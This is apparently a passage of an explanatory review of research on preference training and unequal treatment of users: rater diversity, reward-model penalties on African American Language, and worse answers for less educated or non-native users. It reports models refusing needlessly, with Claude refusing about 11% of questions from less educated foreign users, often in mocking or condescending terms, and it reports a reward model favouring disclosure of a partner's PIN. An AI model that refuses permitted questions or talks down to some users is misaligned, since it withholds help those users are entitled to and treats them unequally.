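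Asking a model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this figure to 60%. The researchers then tested whether training on such answers could teach a model to favour a particular set of values. Models tuned on ordinary answers did little better than the originals, while those tuned on the varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. Another language model supplied the preferences, so it is unclear how well the method would work with people, whose choices are less consistent.

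Broader recruitment may also matter less for some questions than for others. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in a range of situations, and raters from different demographic groups were similarly likely to choose actions showing a given trait. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could also distort ratings, because pressures shared by many raters could push their choices in the same direction. A large group of raters would then supply less independent information than its size suggests. The paper proposes ways to test this but does not establish how large the effect is.

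### Reward models and African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models work equally well on African American Language, which the speech researchers call African American English. They used software to translate 1,843 prompts from a standard test into the dialect, along with a better and a worse answer to each. They then checked how often 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher.

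When text was translated from mainstream English, the accuracy of 17 reward models fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly favoured a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but after translation it favoured the answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 reward models also gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals, even when the prompt was in African American Language. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to reply in mainstream English. Its users may not object to that, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than a standard one. The loss of accuracy is a clearer harm, because training may reward worse answers for these speakers.

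The evidence for a general penalty against African American Language is weaker for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six reward models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear difference. The texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models do not normally score. But the software's translations were also unusual, and speakers of the dialect had earlier rated part of the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have given lower scores to awkward writing as well as to dialect.

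### Answers to less educated and less fluent users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether finished models answer some users less accurately than others. They put a short invented biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and compared the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. On questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On science questions, GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant.

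Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. The researchers suggest that preference training may be partly responsible, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They did not test this explanation.

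These models are long out of date, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures. Later studies with stated identities have had mixed results. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 open-weight models to adopt different identities while judging whether texts were offensive. Needless refusals fell from 87% in an early Llama model to 0.1% in a later one, though they rose between two generations of Google's Gemma. The researchers conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of identity. In a drug-safety task reported in *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), two models did worse for highly educated users.

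People's writing can reveal how fluent they are, even though most people don't introduce themselves with a biography. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at several levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. Several components of fluency were each scored from 1 to 4. A one-point improvement in a component was associated with answers whose quality was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale.

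A request that scored 4 instead of 1 on the most influential component would gain about 0.42 points, twice the gain from a model ten times larger (about 0.21 points). Spelling mistakes rarely carried over into the answers, but weak organisation and a limited vocabulary did. This is a particular problem for people who use a model to improve their writing.

Some of the difference is probably unavoidable. One component measured how relevant and well developed the ideas in a request were, and no model can fully answer a request that leaves out what the person wants. But spelling and punctuation had one of the larger effects, and mistakes in them usually leave the meaning clear. A language model judged the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's. The differences seem smaller for spoken requests. *RedVox* (2026) found that six of eight speech models gave worse responses to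 non-native speakers on tests of safety and fairness. These differences were statistically significant, but the effect was negligible for most models.

None of these studies compares the same model before and after preference training, so they cannot show how much of the disparity that training causes. Some of the disparity may come from the text the models were earlier trained to predict.

### When one side is mistaken

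Developers can check a speech recogniser's output against what someone said, but preference training often has no such reference. A group may be dissatisfied because the model's answers do not meet its needs, or because they are true but unwelcome. Suppose the 20% in the first example believe that antibiotics cure colds, and answer B supports that belief. Training for the least satisfied group would then make the model more likely to spread a dangerous mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

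Some raters who appear to be in the minority may not have a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot or interpret the same question differently. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A method that protects every cluster of dissenting ratings could therefore protect noise. But because removing inconsistent raters changes the result so much, developers would need to check that they were not mostly removing one group.

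It would help to separate questions with checkable answers from those that depend on taste or values. Developers can reward accuracy on the first kind whatever the raters prefer, while the case for protecting minorities is much stronger on the second. Many questions, such as how to advise a dying patient's family, involve both facts and values, so somebody has to decide which parts to treat as factual. Chalkidis found that developers usually make such choices themselves, with little explanation of why they should.

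Personalisation could reduce the conflict over tastes. In the 80/20 example, a model that knew each user's group could give 90% of people the answer they prefer. But it would have to ask about or infer personal characteristics, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that features that remember a user's background could make unequal treatment worse. The inference can also be wrong. A model that advises students on college and guesses their incomes might not mention the Pell Grant to a poor student who writes like a rich one. If it mentioned the grant to everyone, the students who don't need it would take a few seconds to read about it.
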